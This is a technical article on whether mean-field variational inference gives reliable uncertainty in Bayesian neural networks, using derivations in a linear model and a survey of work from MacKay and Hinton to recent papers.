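# Is mean-field variational inference enough for uncertainty in deep neural networks?

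## Bayesian neural networks, variational inference and the mean-field assumption

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than a single value for each. In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data, and the trained network gives one answer per input. Many other settings would have fitted the data about as well, and they may give very different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian neural network keeps all these settings, each in proportion to its plausibility, and the disagreement among their answers shows how uncertain a prediction is. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) motivate this approach in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*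 by pointing out that ordinary deep networks tend to be overconfident, which is dangerous in fields like medical diagnosis, where a silent failure can do great harm.

Nobody can compute the distribution over weights exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners fit a simpler one. The mean-field approximation, the common choice that needs the least computation, treats every weight as statistically independent of the others. This assumption looks wrong because a network's output depends on its weights jointly, but researchers have disagreed on and off since the early 1990s about whether it harms a deep network's predictions.

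### From weights to an uncertain prediction

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x_n$ with their outputs $y_n$. The modeller supplies a prior $p(\theta)$, which says how plausible each setting was before any data came in, and a likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, which says how probable the observed outputs are under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

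$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

To predict the output $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, the network averages over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta_m)$$

In practice, we compute the average using the sum on the right. We draw $M$ settings $\theta_m$ from the posterior, run the network once with each, and average the results. In regression, where the output is a number, the spread of the $M$ outputs is the predictive variance. In classification, we average the class probabilities, so if half the sampled networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the prediction is 0.5, which reflects their disagreement.

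Jospin and colleagues separate the uncertainty that comes from noise in the data (aleatoric) from the uncertainty that comes from having too little data to determine the weights (epistemic). The mean-field dispute concerns epistemic uncertainty. A common test case has two groups of training points with an empty gap between them. The sampled networks make similar predictions near the data, which constrain them, and one would expect their predictions to vary more across the gap. Researchers call this extra variance in-between uncertainty.

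### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For any one setting of the weights, the numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute. The denominator, called the evidence, is hard to compute because it is an integral with one dimension per weight. A grid with ten values for each weight of a 1,000-weight network, which is tiny by current standards, would have $10^{1000}$ points. Choosing points at random works no better, because the posterior is exponentially small except in narrow regions, as Barber and Bishop wrote in *Ensemble Learning for Multi-Layer Networks* (1997), and nobody knows beforehand where those regions are.

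There are also very many such regions, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 50 hidden units therefore has 50 factorial, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, equivalent arrangements of any one solution. The two broad strategies that remain are to draw samples from the posterior with a Markov chain, which is slow, and to approximate the posterior with the nearest distribution of some convenient shape.

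### Variational inference

Variational inference takes the second course. It fixes a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and chooses the member closest to the posterior, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(\theta) \log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\, d\theta$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It contains the very posterior that nobody can compute, but a rearrangement of Bayes' rule gets round this:

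$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big)$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the first part, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), must lower the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood and the prior. It is a lower bound on the log evidence because a divergence is never negative.

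Two forces act on $q$ in this objective. The expected log-likelihood rewards distributions that put their mass on weights that fit the data. The divergence from the prior charges for every departure from it. When prior and approximation are both independent Gaussians, the charge is a sum over weights, and a weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, under a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, contributes

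$$\log \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The KL penalty for a weight is zero when its approximate posterior equals the prior. So if a weight does not improve the fit, the loss is lowest when the two are equal, which matters a good deal in wide networks.

The divergence is not symmetric. In the direction used here, it penalises $q$ heavily for putting mass where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out regions where the posterior has plenty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but neither weight alone. The posterior is then a long, narrow diagonal ridge in the plane of the two weights. An independent Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it fits inside. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of inference methods for penalised regression, describes mean-field fits as generally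 too compact for this reason and finds that the problem grows with the correlation. For the same reason, when a posterior has many separate regions of high probability, a single Gaussian usually settles on one of them.

### Three kinds of Gaussian, and what they cost

Almost all work on this question uses Gaussian approximations, which differ in the covariances between weights that they keep. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, ignoring biases, so every ordinary Gaussian over them needs 10,000 means.

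A mean-field Gaussian adds one variance per weight, 10,000 more numbers, and its covariance matrix is diagonal:

$$q(\theta) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(\theta_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

A full-covariance Gaussian lets every pair of weights in this layer correlate. Its covariance matrix is symmetric, with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so it has $10{,}000 \times 10{,}001 / 2 = 50{,}005{,}000$ free entries. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) point out in *Liberty or Depth* that even full-covariance variational inference normally treats different layers as independent of each other.

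Structured covariances lie between these extremes. A Kronecker-factored Gaussian, also called a matrix variate Gaussian, builds the covariance matrix from two smaller ones, $\Sigma = V \otimes U$, where $V$ describes how weights from different inputs vary together and $U$ does the same for different outputs. The covariance between two weights is the product of one entry from each. Both matrices are 100 by 100 and symmetric, so together they have 10,100 free entries, only slightly more than the diagonal. The variances must also be products, so this family cannot set each weight's variance independently. The mean-field family can, but it leaves out correlations, so neither family contains the other.

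A low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance keeps a separate variance term for every weight and adds a few directions in which many weights move together:

$$C = \mathrm{diag}(d_1^2, \dots, d_k^2) + \sum_{i=1}^{s} s_i s_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Barber and Bishop proposed this form for neural networks. It takes $k(s+1)$ numbers for $k$ weights and $s$ directions, so the count grows linearly with $k$. The added directions can capture the strongest posterior correlations.

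| Covariance | Free entries for a 100-by-100 layer | Correlations kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal (mean-field) | 10,000 | none |
| Kronecker-factored | 10,100 | products of an input term and an output term |
| Diagonal plus 1 direction | 20,000 | the strongest single pattern |
| Diagonal plus 20 directions | 210,000 | the 20 strongest patterns |
| Full | 50,005,000 | all within the layer |

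A network can have correlated weights without extra parameters. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes the weight matrix as a product $AB^{\mathsf T}$ of two thin matrices and puts independent distributions on the entries of $A$ and $B$. Weights that depend on the same entries then vary together. With a rank of 10, the layer above has 2,000 factor entries instead of 10,000 weights, but its weight matrix can only have rank 10 or less.

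Modelling correlations between weights increases computation time as well as storage. For a layer of width $K$, Farquhar and colleagues say the time for a forward pass grows as $K^2$ under mean-field and $K^3$ under the Kronecker-factored methods. They list $K^{12}$ for full covariance, which seems too high. The covariance matrix has $K^2$ rows, and factorising a matrix with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps, so $K^6$ looks like the right order. At a width of 100, that is about a trillion operations for one layer. They report that in practice even efficient structured methods take more than twice as long per pass through the training data as comparable mean-field methods.

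Most papers on Bayesian deep learning use "mean-field" for the fully diagonal case, but *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) applies it to a looser family, in which the neurons are independent but the input weights of any one neuron may correlate freely. This family would have 505,000 covariance entries on the 100-by-100 layer. Because the definitions differ, a result about one version does not necessarily apply to the other.

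### The argument in the 1990s

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a Laplace approximation, which trains the network as usual and then fits a Gaussian around the solution from the curvature of the posterior at that point. MacKay found that a diagonal covariance matrix was "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters" (quoted by Farquhar and colleagues). The full matrix was needed to produce error bars that widened away from the data.

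A year later Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, treated the weights as independent anyway. They framed training as a data compression problem, in which a sender transmits a trained network and its remaining errors in as few bits as possible, and a weight specified less precisely takes fewer bits. The objective they minimised is the negative ELBO, with one mean and one variance per weight. They knew of MacKay's correlations, but argued that he had measured covariances around a point found by ordinary training, whereas their algorithm moved the whole Gaussian during learning. Because their objective overestimates the bits needed when the noise is correlated, they expected learning to favour solutions where the noise in different weights really is independent. They admitted that it was "not clear how much is lost" and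 said that simulations were under way.

Their one experiment gave mixed results. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. The method reached a relative error of 0.286, where 1 is the score for always guessing the average. Simple weight decay, the usual remedy for overfitting, reached 0.317, and the same network without any penalty reached 0.967. To get their result, however, they had to start the penalty on the weights at a twentieth of its proper size and raise it in stages. When they applied the full penalty from the start, the weights all collapsed to the same uninformative value and the network predicted the average for every case. This solution had the lowest total loss of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights.

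Barber and Bishop then removed the independence assumption. Their 1997 conference paper and a longer 1998 chapter, *Ensemble learning in Bayesian neural networks*, extended the method to full-covariance Gaussians for networks with one hidden layer. ("Ensemble learning" was the name for variational inference at the time.) On a toy posterior with two parameters, the Laplace approximation had a KL divergence of 41, the best diagonal Gaussian 4.6 and the best full-covariance Gaussian 3.9. Nearly all of the gain came from fitting the Gaussian to the posterior as a whole rather than from modelling correlations. On the Boston house price benchmark, a network with four hidden units had a test error of 0.22 with one added direction of covariance, 0.28 with a diagonal Gaussian and 0.33 with Laplace. This is a single small comparison without error bars, and it scores only the average prediction, so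 it does not show whether the uncertainty improved.

All of these methods suited only small, simple networks. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, published in 2011, introduced a version based on random sampling that works for most architectures. Modern implementations similarly sample each weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, run the network, and adjust the means and standard deviations by gradient descent. With a diagonal covariance, this is barely harder than ordinary training, and mean-field became the usual choice for variational inference in large networks. The textbook objection to it persists. In November 2026, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* listed posterior correlations and non-Gaussian features among the things the approximation cannot capture.

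### What to compare an approximation with

Checking whether an approximation is faithful requires something close to the true posterior. The literature mainly uses two substitutes for it, both of which go back to Neal's work in the 1990s, collected in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to simulate its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. If the algorithm runs for long enough, the accepted positions are samples from the true posterior. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), a single sample from a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes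 through the training data, and the paper's experiments spread the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) reports that HMC is poorly suited to ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds. A finite run of HMC therefore only estimates the true posterior, and the estimate becomes less reliable as networks grow.

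The infinite-width Gaussian process avoids sampling. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The output of a very wide layer is a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem a Bayesian network with suitable priors approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior of that process can be computed exactly with linear algebra. The prior variance of the weights must shrink as the layers widen. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that the common choice of a standard normal prior on every weight gives a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, which is far too large for data on a scale of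 one. With sensible priors, they found close agreement between HMC and the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers. They did not run HMC on deeper networks because they could not be confident that it had converged, so the infinite-width model is the only reference for those networks.

Neither stand-in is practical for a large image classifier with its full training set, at least not routinely. Papers on large networks mostly score predictions against held-out data instead. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of $-\log p(y_n \mid x_n, D)$ over test cases. A network that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on that case, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

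$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\big|$$

If the network is right on 80 of 100 predictions made with 90 per cent confidence, that bin has a gap of 0.1. Lower is better for both measures. A useless model can still have a low ECE, since a classifier that always reports the overall class frequencies is well calibrated. Both scores also depend on where the test points lie. A test set with no points between two clusters cannot show that a model lacks in-between uncertainty.

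### Two distances and two tests

The ELBO measures closeness in weight space, between distributions over parameters. Users care about function space, the distribution over input-output functions that those parameters induce, and closeness in one space does not guarantee closeness in the other. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten moves the weights a long way without changing the function. Two distributions can therefore occupy entirely separate regions of weight space and give identical predictions. Conversely, an approximation can match the mean and variance of every weight and still get the predictive variance wrong, because that variance also depends on how the weights vary together.

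Passing two distributions through the same network cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so an approximation very close to the posterior in weight space is at least as close in function space. A mean-field Gaussian is seldom that close to the whole posterior, if only because the posterior contains rearranged copies of each solution. When the divergence is large, its size is a poor indicator of how good the predictions are.

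Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, uses an analogy to explain why a crude distribution over weights might be good enough. A uniform distribution approximates a Gaussian poorly, but a well-known formula turns uniform random numbers into exactly Gaussian ones. The distributions that can be produced from a simple one depend on the function applied to it, and a deep network is a very flexible function. Farquhar allows exceptions where the distribution over weights itself matters, such as continual learning, in which the posterior from one task becomes the prior for the next.

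Foong and colleagues give two criteria, both in function space, for whether an approximation works. First, the approximating family must contain good approximations to the posterior. Second, the method must select one of them. If the family contains no good approximation, only a richer family or a different network will help, not a better optimiser or a different prior. If it does contain good approximations but training doesn't select them, extra covariance parameters may not help, and the problem is probably the objective or the optimiser. Hinton and van Camp's collapsed network seems to fail the second criterion, since their family contained a much better predictor than the one that minimised the training objective.

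Researchers disagree about what counts as a good approximation. For Foong and colleagues, it must be faithful to the exact predictive distribution in whatever features the task needs, and they test this on small regression problems where a reference exists. Farquhar and colleagues defend mean-field in deep networks with two hypotheses about what depth makes possible, and for large models they rely on accuracy, NLL and ECE. An approximation can meet one standard and fail the other, especially since the exact posterior is not always the best predictor. In some experiments, an artificially sharpened, or "cold", posterior did better on test data.

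## What ignoring correlations does to predictions in a linear model

In Bayesian linear regression, the exact posterior and its best mean-field approximation both have closed formulas, so we can compare them without using HMC or another method to approximate the exact posterior. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, $y = \theta^{\mathsf T} x + \epsilon$. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. The last layer of a regression network has the same form, with the values of the hidden units as inputs.

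### The best diagonal approximation to a Gaussian

The posterior of this model is exactly Gaussian, with some mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The algebra is easier with the inverse of the covariance, the precision matrix:

$$\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^{\mathsf T} X + \alpha I$$

Each row of $X$ is one training input. High precision in a direction means low variance there. The prior contributes precision $\alpha$ in every direction, and the data add more in the directions where the inputs lie.

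Now take a diagonal Gaussian $q$ with mean $m$ and variances $d_1, \dots, d_P$, where $P$ is the number of weights. Leaving out terms that do not depend on $q$, its divergence from the posterior is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(m-\mu)^{\mathsf T} \Lambda (m-\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{P} \big(\Lambda_{ii} d_i - \log d_i\big)\Big] + \text{const}$$

The first term is smallest at $m = \mu$, so the best mean-field approximation has exactly the right mean. Each variance appears in a term of its own, with derivative $\Lambda_{ii} - 1/d_i$, which is zero at

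$$d_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}$$

The off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$, which carry the correlations, have dropped out. This leaves the variance that weight $i$ would have if all the other weights were known exactly. The true variance, $\Sigma_{ii}$, also includes the uncertainty from not knowing them. Turner and Sahani (2011) gave an early statement of this solution in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*.

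Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, put it in a form that makes its effect on predictions easier to see. The posterior has $P$ perpendicular principal axes $v_q$, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, with variance $\delta_q$ along each. Let $w_{iq}$ be the squared cosine of the angle between axis $q$ and the coordinate axis of weight $i$. For each weight these numbers add up to one, and

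$$d_i = \Big(\sum_q \frac{w_{iq}}{\delta_q}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{ii} = \sum_q w_{iq}\, \delta_q$$

The mean-field variance of a single model weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the variances along the principal axes, and its true variance is the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so mean-field never overestimates the variance of any single weight.

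### An example with two weights

Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and suppose that there are ten training inputs, five at $(1,1)$ and five at $(-1,-1)$. All of them lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. They add 20 units of precision along that line and none across it:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -10 \\ -10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

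The data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior, so the weights have a strong negative correlation, about −0.91. Mean-field fits a diagonal Gaussian that gives each weight a variance of 1/11. Because the two variances are equal, the variance is 1/11 in every direction. The predictive variance (without the noise) at an input of length one is as follows.

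| Direction of the input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the data, $x_1 = x_2$ | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1.91 |
| Across the data, $x_1 = -x_2$ | 1 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.09 |
| Along one coordinate axis | 11/21 ≈ 0.524 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 0.17 |

The mean-field approximation is too uncertain where the data are and far too confident everywhere else in the table. The variance of the sum of two weights is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which in the exact posterior is 11/21 + 11/21 − 20/21 = 2/21. A diagonal Gaussian has zero covariance, so if it kept the correct variance for each weight, the variance of the sum would be 22/21, eleven times too large. Minimising the divergence removes most of this excess by shrinking both variances to 1/11. It doesn't shrink them further because that would worsen the fit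 to the posterior in the direction perpendicular to the data, where the posterior is wide.

The error depends on which coordinates we use. If we described the inputs by their positions along and across the line, the precision matrix would be diagonal, with entries 21 and 1, and mean-field would be exact.

The two ratios along the principal axes, 1.91 and 0.09, average exactly 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for any Gaussian posterior and any number of weights. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of mean-field variances $d_i$, the trace of $\Lambda S$ is $\sum_i \Lambda_{ii} d_i$, which equals $P$ because every term is 1. Computing the same trace along the principal axes gives the sum of the ratios, so their average is 1.

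Rescaling gives an intuitive explanation for this rule, although they write that they have none. If we multiply every variance in $q$ by the same factor $c$, the part of the divergence that changes is $\frac{1}{2}\left(c\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda S) - P \log c\right)$. If the ratios averaged more than 1, a factor slightly below 1 would lower the divergence, so $q$ could not have been the best fit. The argument doesn't require $S$ to be diagonal, so it applies to every Gaussian family that permits overall rescaling, including the Kronecker-factored one. If such an approximation is too narrow along one principal axis, it must be too wide along another.

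The rule also limits how much mean-field can overestimate the predictive variance. The ratios are positive and add up to $P$, so none can exceed $P$. Mean-field can therefore at most double the predictive variance along the data when there are two weights, but with a thousand weights the limit is a factor of a thousand, which hardly restricts the error.

### The older account: too little variance

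Textbooks usually describe mean-field variational inference as overconfident, and it is overconfident about individual variables. In *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani analyse a time series in which each value is $\lambda$ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Consecutive values have correlation $\lambda$, and a mean-field approximation that treats two of them as independent gives each $1 - \lambda^2$ times its true variance. For slowly changing series, with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.999, the approximate variance is between about 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent of the true variance.

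Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that, for any Gaussian target, the mean-field variance of a variable is never larger than the true one, and that at least one variance is strictly smaller whenever the target has correlations. They also study entropy, which for a Gaussian is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the volume it occupies. Smaller variances reduce the volume, but removing correlations increases it, since a round cloud fills more space than a tilted, narrow one with the same individual variances. They show that the first effect is always larger. In the two-weight example, the smaller variances lower the entropy by 1.75 and removing the correlation adds back 0.88, so the entropy of $q$ is 0.88 too low.

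For a Gaussian target, this shortfall in entropy is also the KL divergence that variational inference minimises, but a small divergence does not guarantee accurate variances. Margossian and Saul consider $n$ variables in which every pair has the same positive correlation $\varepsilon$. As $n$ grows, the divergence per variable goes to zero, yet each mean-field variance falls towards $1-\varepsilon$ times the true variance. With a correlation of 0.9, each variance therefore approaches a tenth of its true value.

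Real posteriors are seldom Gaussian, so Margossian and Saul also ran mean-field inference on five standard statistical models with between 3 and 305 variables and compared the variances with those from 16,000 Markov chain samples. Mean-field underestimated the variances on average in every model, though it overestimated some individual ones. In a sixth case, a mixture of well-separated clusters, the approximation fit only one cluster, which can make the underestimate arbitrarily large. They also cite a counterexample by Turner and Sahani, a mixture of heavily overlapping Gaussians whose entropy mean-field overestimates.

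Changing the objective can correct the individual variances. Margossian and Saul point out that in their equal-correlation example, minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the posterior to $q$, recovers them exactly. This helps someone who wants an error bar on a single meaningful parameter, such as the effect of a treatment, but it does not help with prediction near the data. In the two-weight example, it would give the uncorrected diagonal Gaussian described earlier, whose variance along the data is eleven times too large, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary mean-field.

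### Predictions at the training inputs

A prediction depends on $\theta^{\mathsf T} x$, whose variance $x^{\mathsf T} \Sigma x$ includes the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. Whether mean-field has too much or too little predictive variance therefore depends on where the inputs lie. If they are equally likely to come from any direction, the expected predictive variance is proportional to the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the individual variances. Mean-field makes each of these either too small or correct, so for such inputs Odgers and colleagues agree with the older account that the predictions are overconfident on average.

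Test inputs usually resemble the training inputs instead. For these, Odgers and colleagues prove the opposite. Along the first principal component of the training inputs, the direction in which they vary most, mean-field never has less predictive variance than the exact posterior. Averaged over all $N$ training inputs, the excess is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \big(x_n^{\mathsf T} S x_n - x_n^{\mathsf T} \Sigma x_n\big) = \frac{\alpha \sigma^2}{N}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

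The proof starts by rearranging the formula for $\Lambda$, which shows that the average of $x_n x_n^{\mathsf T}$ over the training inputs is $(\sigma^2/N)(\Lambda - \alpha I)$. Multiplying by $S$ and taking the trace gives the average mean-field variance, $(\sigma^2/N)(P - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,S)$, because $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda S) = P$. The same steps give $(\sigma^2/N)(P - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)$ for the exact posterior, because $\Lambda\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, whose trace is also $P$. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the result.

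According to this formula, the excess at the training inputs is a constant times the shortfall over all directions. The underestimate in the older account and the overestimate that Odgers and colleagues found thus come from the same error. In the two-weight example, the exact trace is 1.05 and the mean-field trace is 0.18, so the excess should be a tenth of 0.87, or 0.087. This matches the difference at the input $(1,1)$, where the mean-field variance is 2/11 and the exact variance is 2/21.

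The theorem concerns an average, so mean-field can still be overconfident at a training input far from the main directions of the data. It also gives only the sign of the error, not its size. Neither average can exceed $\sigma^2 P/N$, so with far more observations than weights the excess is negligible next to the noise in the outputs. The excess can be large when there are at least as many weights as observations, as is usual in deep learning. Odgers and colleagues assume the same prior variance for every weight, but the algebra also works for any independent Gaussian prior, since mean-field underestimates every individual variance.

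### Many weights and few directions of data

The effect grows when the data occupy only a few directions in a space of many weights. Suppose the inputs still lie on one line, now the diagonal $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ in $P$ dimensions, and the data still add a total of 20 units of precision along it. Each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is then $1 + 20/P$.

| Number of weights | Exact variance along the data | Mean-field variance, all directions | Ratio along the data | Ratio across the data |
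| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.048 | 0.444 | 9.3 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 0.048 | 0.865 | 18.2 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 0.048 | 0.981 | 20.6 | 0.98 |

The trend follows from the harmonic mean, because the posterior has one narrow axis and $P-1$ axes that are still at the prior variance of 1. As $P$ grows, the wide axes dominate the mean. The equal-correlation example of Margossian and Saul has the opposite shape, with one wide axis and many narrow ones. Mean-field then takes the variance of the narrow axes and is far too confident along the wide one.

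With 1,024 weights, mean-field closely matches the variance of each weight (0.981, against a true value of 0.999) but makes the predictive variance about twenty times too large. The error comes from the correlations it ignores. Any two weights have a correlation of only about −0.001, but there are more than half a million pairs, and together their negative covariances cancel 95 per cent of the variance along the data.

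Odgers and colleagues state as a proposition that, as the number of weights $P$ goes to infinity, the mean-field predictive variance at any input returns to its prior value, as though there had been no data. The proposition needs a condition on the scale of the data that they do not give. Their proof, in Appendix A.7, drops a term equal to the total precision along the data divided by $P$, which vanishes only if the total precision grows more slowly than $P$. In their set-up, each input is $\varepsilon(1, \dots, 1)$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a Gaussian of fixed variance, so every added weight makes the inputs longer. The total precision then grows in proportion to $P$, and the term does not vanish.

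In the ten-observation example, if the inputs are $(1, \dots, 1)$ and $(-1, \dots, -1)$ at their full length, every diagonal entry of $\Lambda$ is 11, regardless of the number of weights. The mean-field variance of each weight therefore stays at 1/11 instead of returning to 1, but the predictions are still worse than in the table. With 1,024 weights, the exact predictive variance at a training input is 0.1 and the mean-field predictive variance is 93, a ratio of 931.

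The proposition does hold if the inputs keep a fixed length as weights are added, as in the table. It also holds if the prior variance of each weight shrinks in proportion to $1/P$, as it does under the usual priors for wide networks. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar return to the prior for one class of wide networks.

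A linear model can also fit curves if its inputs are fixed non-linear functions of the original variable. Odgers and colleagues fitted the function $\mathrm{sinc}(x)$, a ripple that dies away on both sides, with radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped bumps centred at different points. The exact posterior gave very similar predictions with 16 bumps and with 1,024. Mean-field matched it well with 16, but with 1,024 its uncertainty bands were much too wide where there was plenty of data.

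Mean-field had looked better in an earlier demonstration. In their 2021 talk *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues fitted a linear model with 21 bumps, spaced one unit apart. Mean-field was overconfident about the weights, as expected, but they described its predictions as "quite accurate". The two results are compatible. Bumps at that spacing overlap appreciably only with their near neighbours, so few other weights can compensate for a change in any one weight. With 1,024 bumps, hundreds of weights can offset one another's changes and leave the curve almost the same.

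### Correcting the variance with a temperature

If mean-field has too much variance near the data, one remedy is to scale it down with a cold posterior, which raises the whole posterior density to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. For a Gaussian posterior, this multiplies the covariance by $T$ and leaves the mean unchanged, and it has the same effect on the best mean-field fit. Practical variational methods more often temper only the likelihood, which is equivalent to changing the weight of the prior term in the ELBO. In a linear model, this also changes the mean. Odgers and colleagues temper the whole posterior because the mean is already right and they want to correct only the variance.

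The best temperature in a given direction is the reciprocal of the ratio in the tables. With two weights, it is 0.52 along the data and 11 across them, and with 1,024 weights, it is 0.05 and 1.02. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, which measured the NLL on new outputs over 10,000 repetitions. For test points along the data, lowering the temperature improved the NLL until the predictions matched those of the exact posterior, and the gain was far larger with 1,024 weights. With that many weights, mean-field at $T = 1$ did much worse than using the single most probable weight setting with no uncertainty about the weights. For test points across the data, a temperature above 1 improved the NLL when there were two weights, and a temperature of about 1 was best when there were 1,024.

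They then tested real regression datasets from the public UCI repository, using 500 radial basis functions. They sorted each dataset by one feature and set aside part of it as out-of-distribution test data, then split the rest at random into training and in-distribution test sets. Over 15 such splits, they looked for the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones by several measures, including KL divergence in both directions. For training and in-distribution test data, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and measure. For out-of-distribution data, it was always higher than for in-distribution data, and often above 1.

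So no single temperature corrects both errors. Someone who tunes it on held-out data from the training distribution will probably choose a cold one, which worsens the overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment measured distance from the exact posterior predictions, so it shows that cooling can repair an approximation error when the prior and likelihood are fixed. Other researchers have traced the benefit of cold posteriors to data augmentation or to badly chosen priors and likelihoods, and Odgers and colleagues do not dispute those causes.

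### What carries over to deep networks

The theorem applies directly to a regression network with Gaussian noise in which only the last layer's weights are uncertain, because such a network is a linear model on fixed features. For networks with uncertainty in every layer, Odgers and colleagues offer an analogy and a small experiment. The analogy draws on earlier work, which found that the training loss of deep networks curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. A posterior of that shape is narrow in a few directions and wide in very many others, like the one in the 1,024-weight example.

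In their experiment, Odgers and colleagues trained two mean-field networks of depth 2 on the same one-dimensional sine-wave data, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network had much broader uncertainty bands in the region where the data lay. The linear theory predicts this, but the result is weak evidence because there was no exact posterior to compare with, and a wider network can also be more uncertain under exact inference if its prior allows more varied functions. In the slides for their conference talk, Odgers and colleagues call the extension to deep learning a conjecture.

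Foong and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared deep mean-field networks with a reference, the infinite-width Gaussian process, on two clusters of data. The networks were somewhat too uncertain at the clusters, and between them their standard deviation was often about ten times too small. Both errors are in the direction that the linear model predicts, but this does not prove that they have the same cause as in the linear model.

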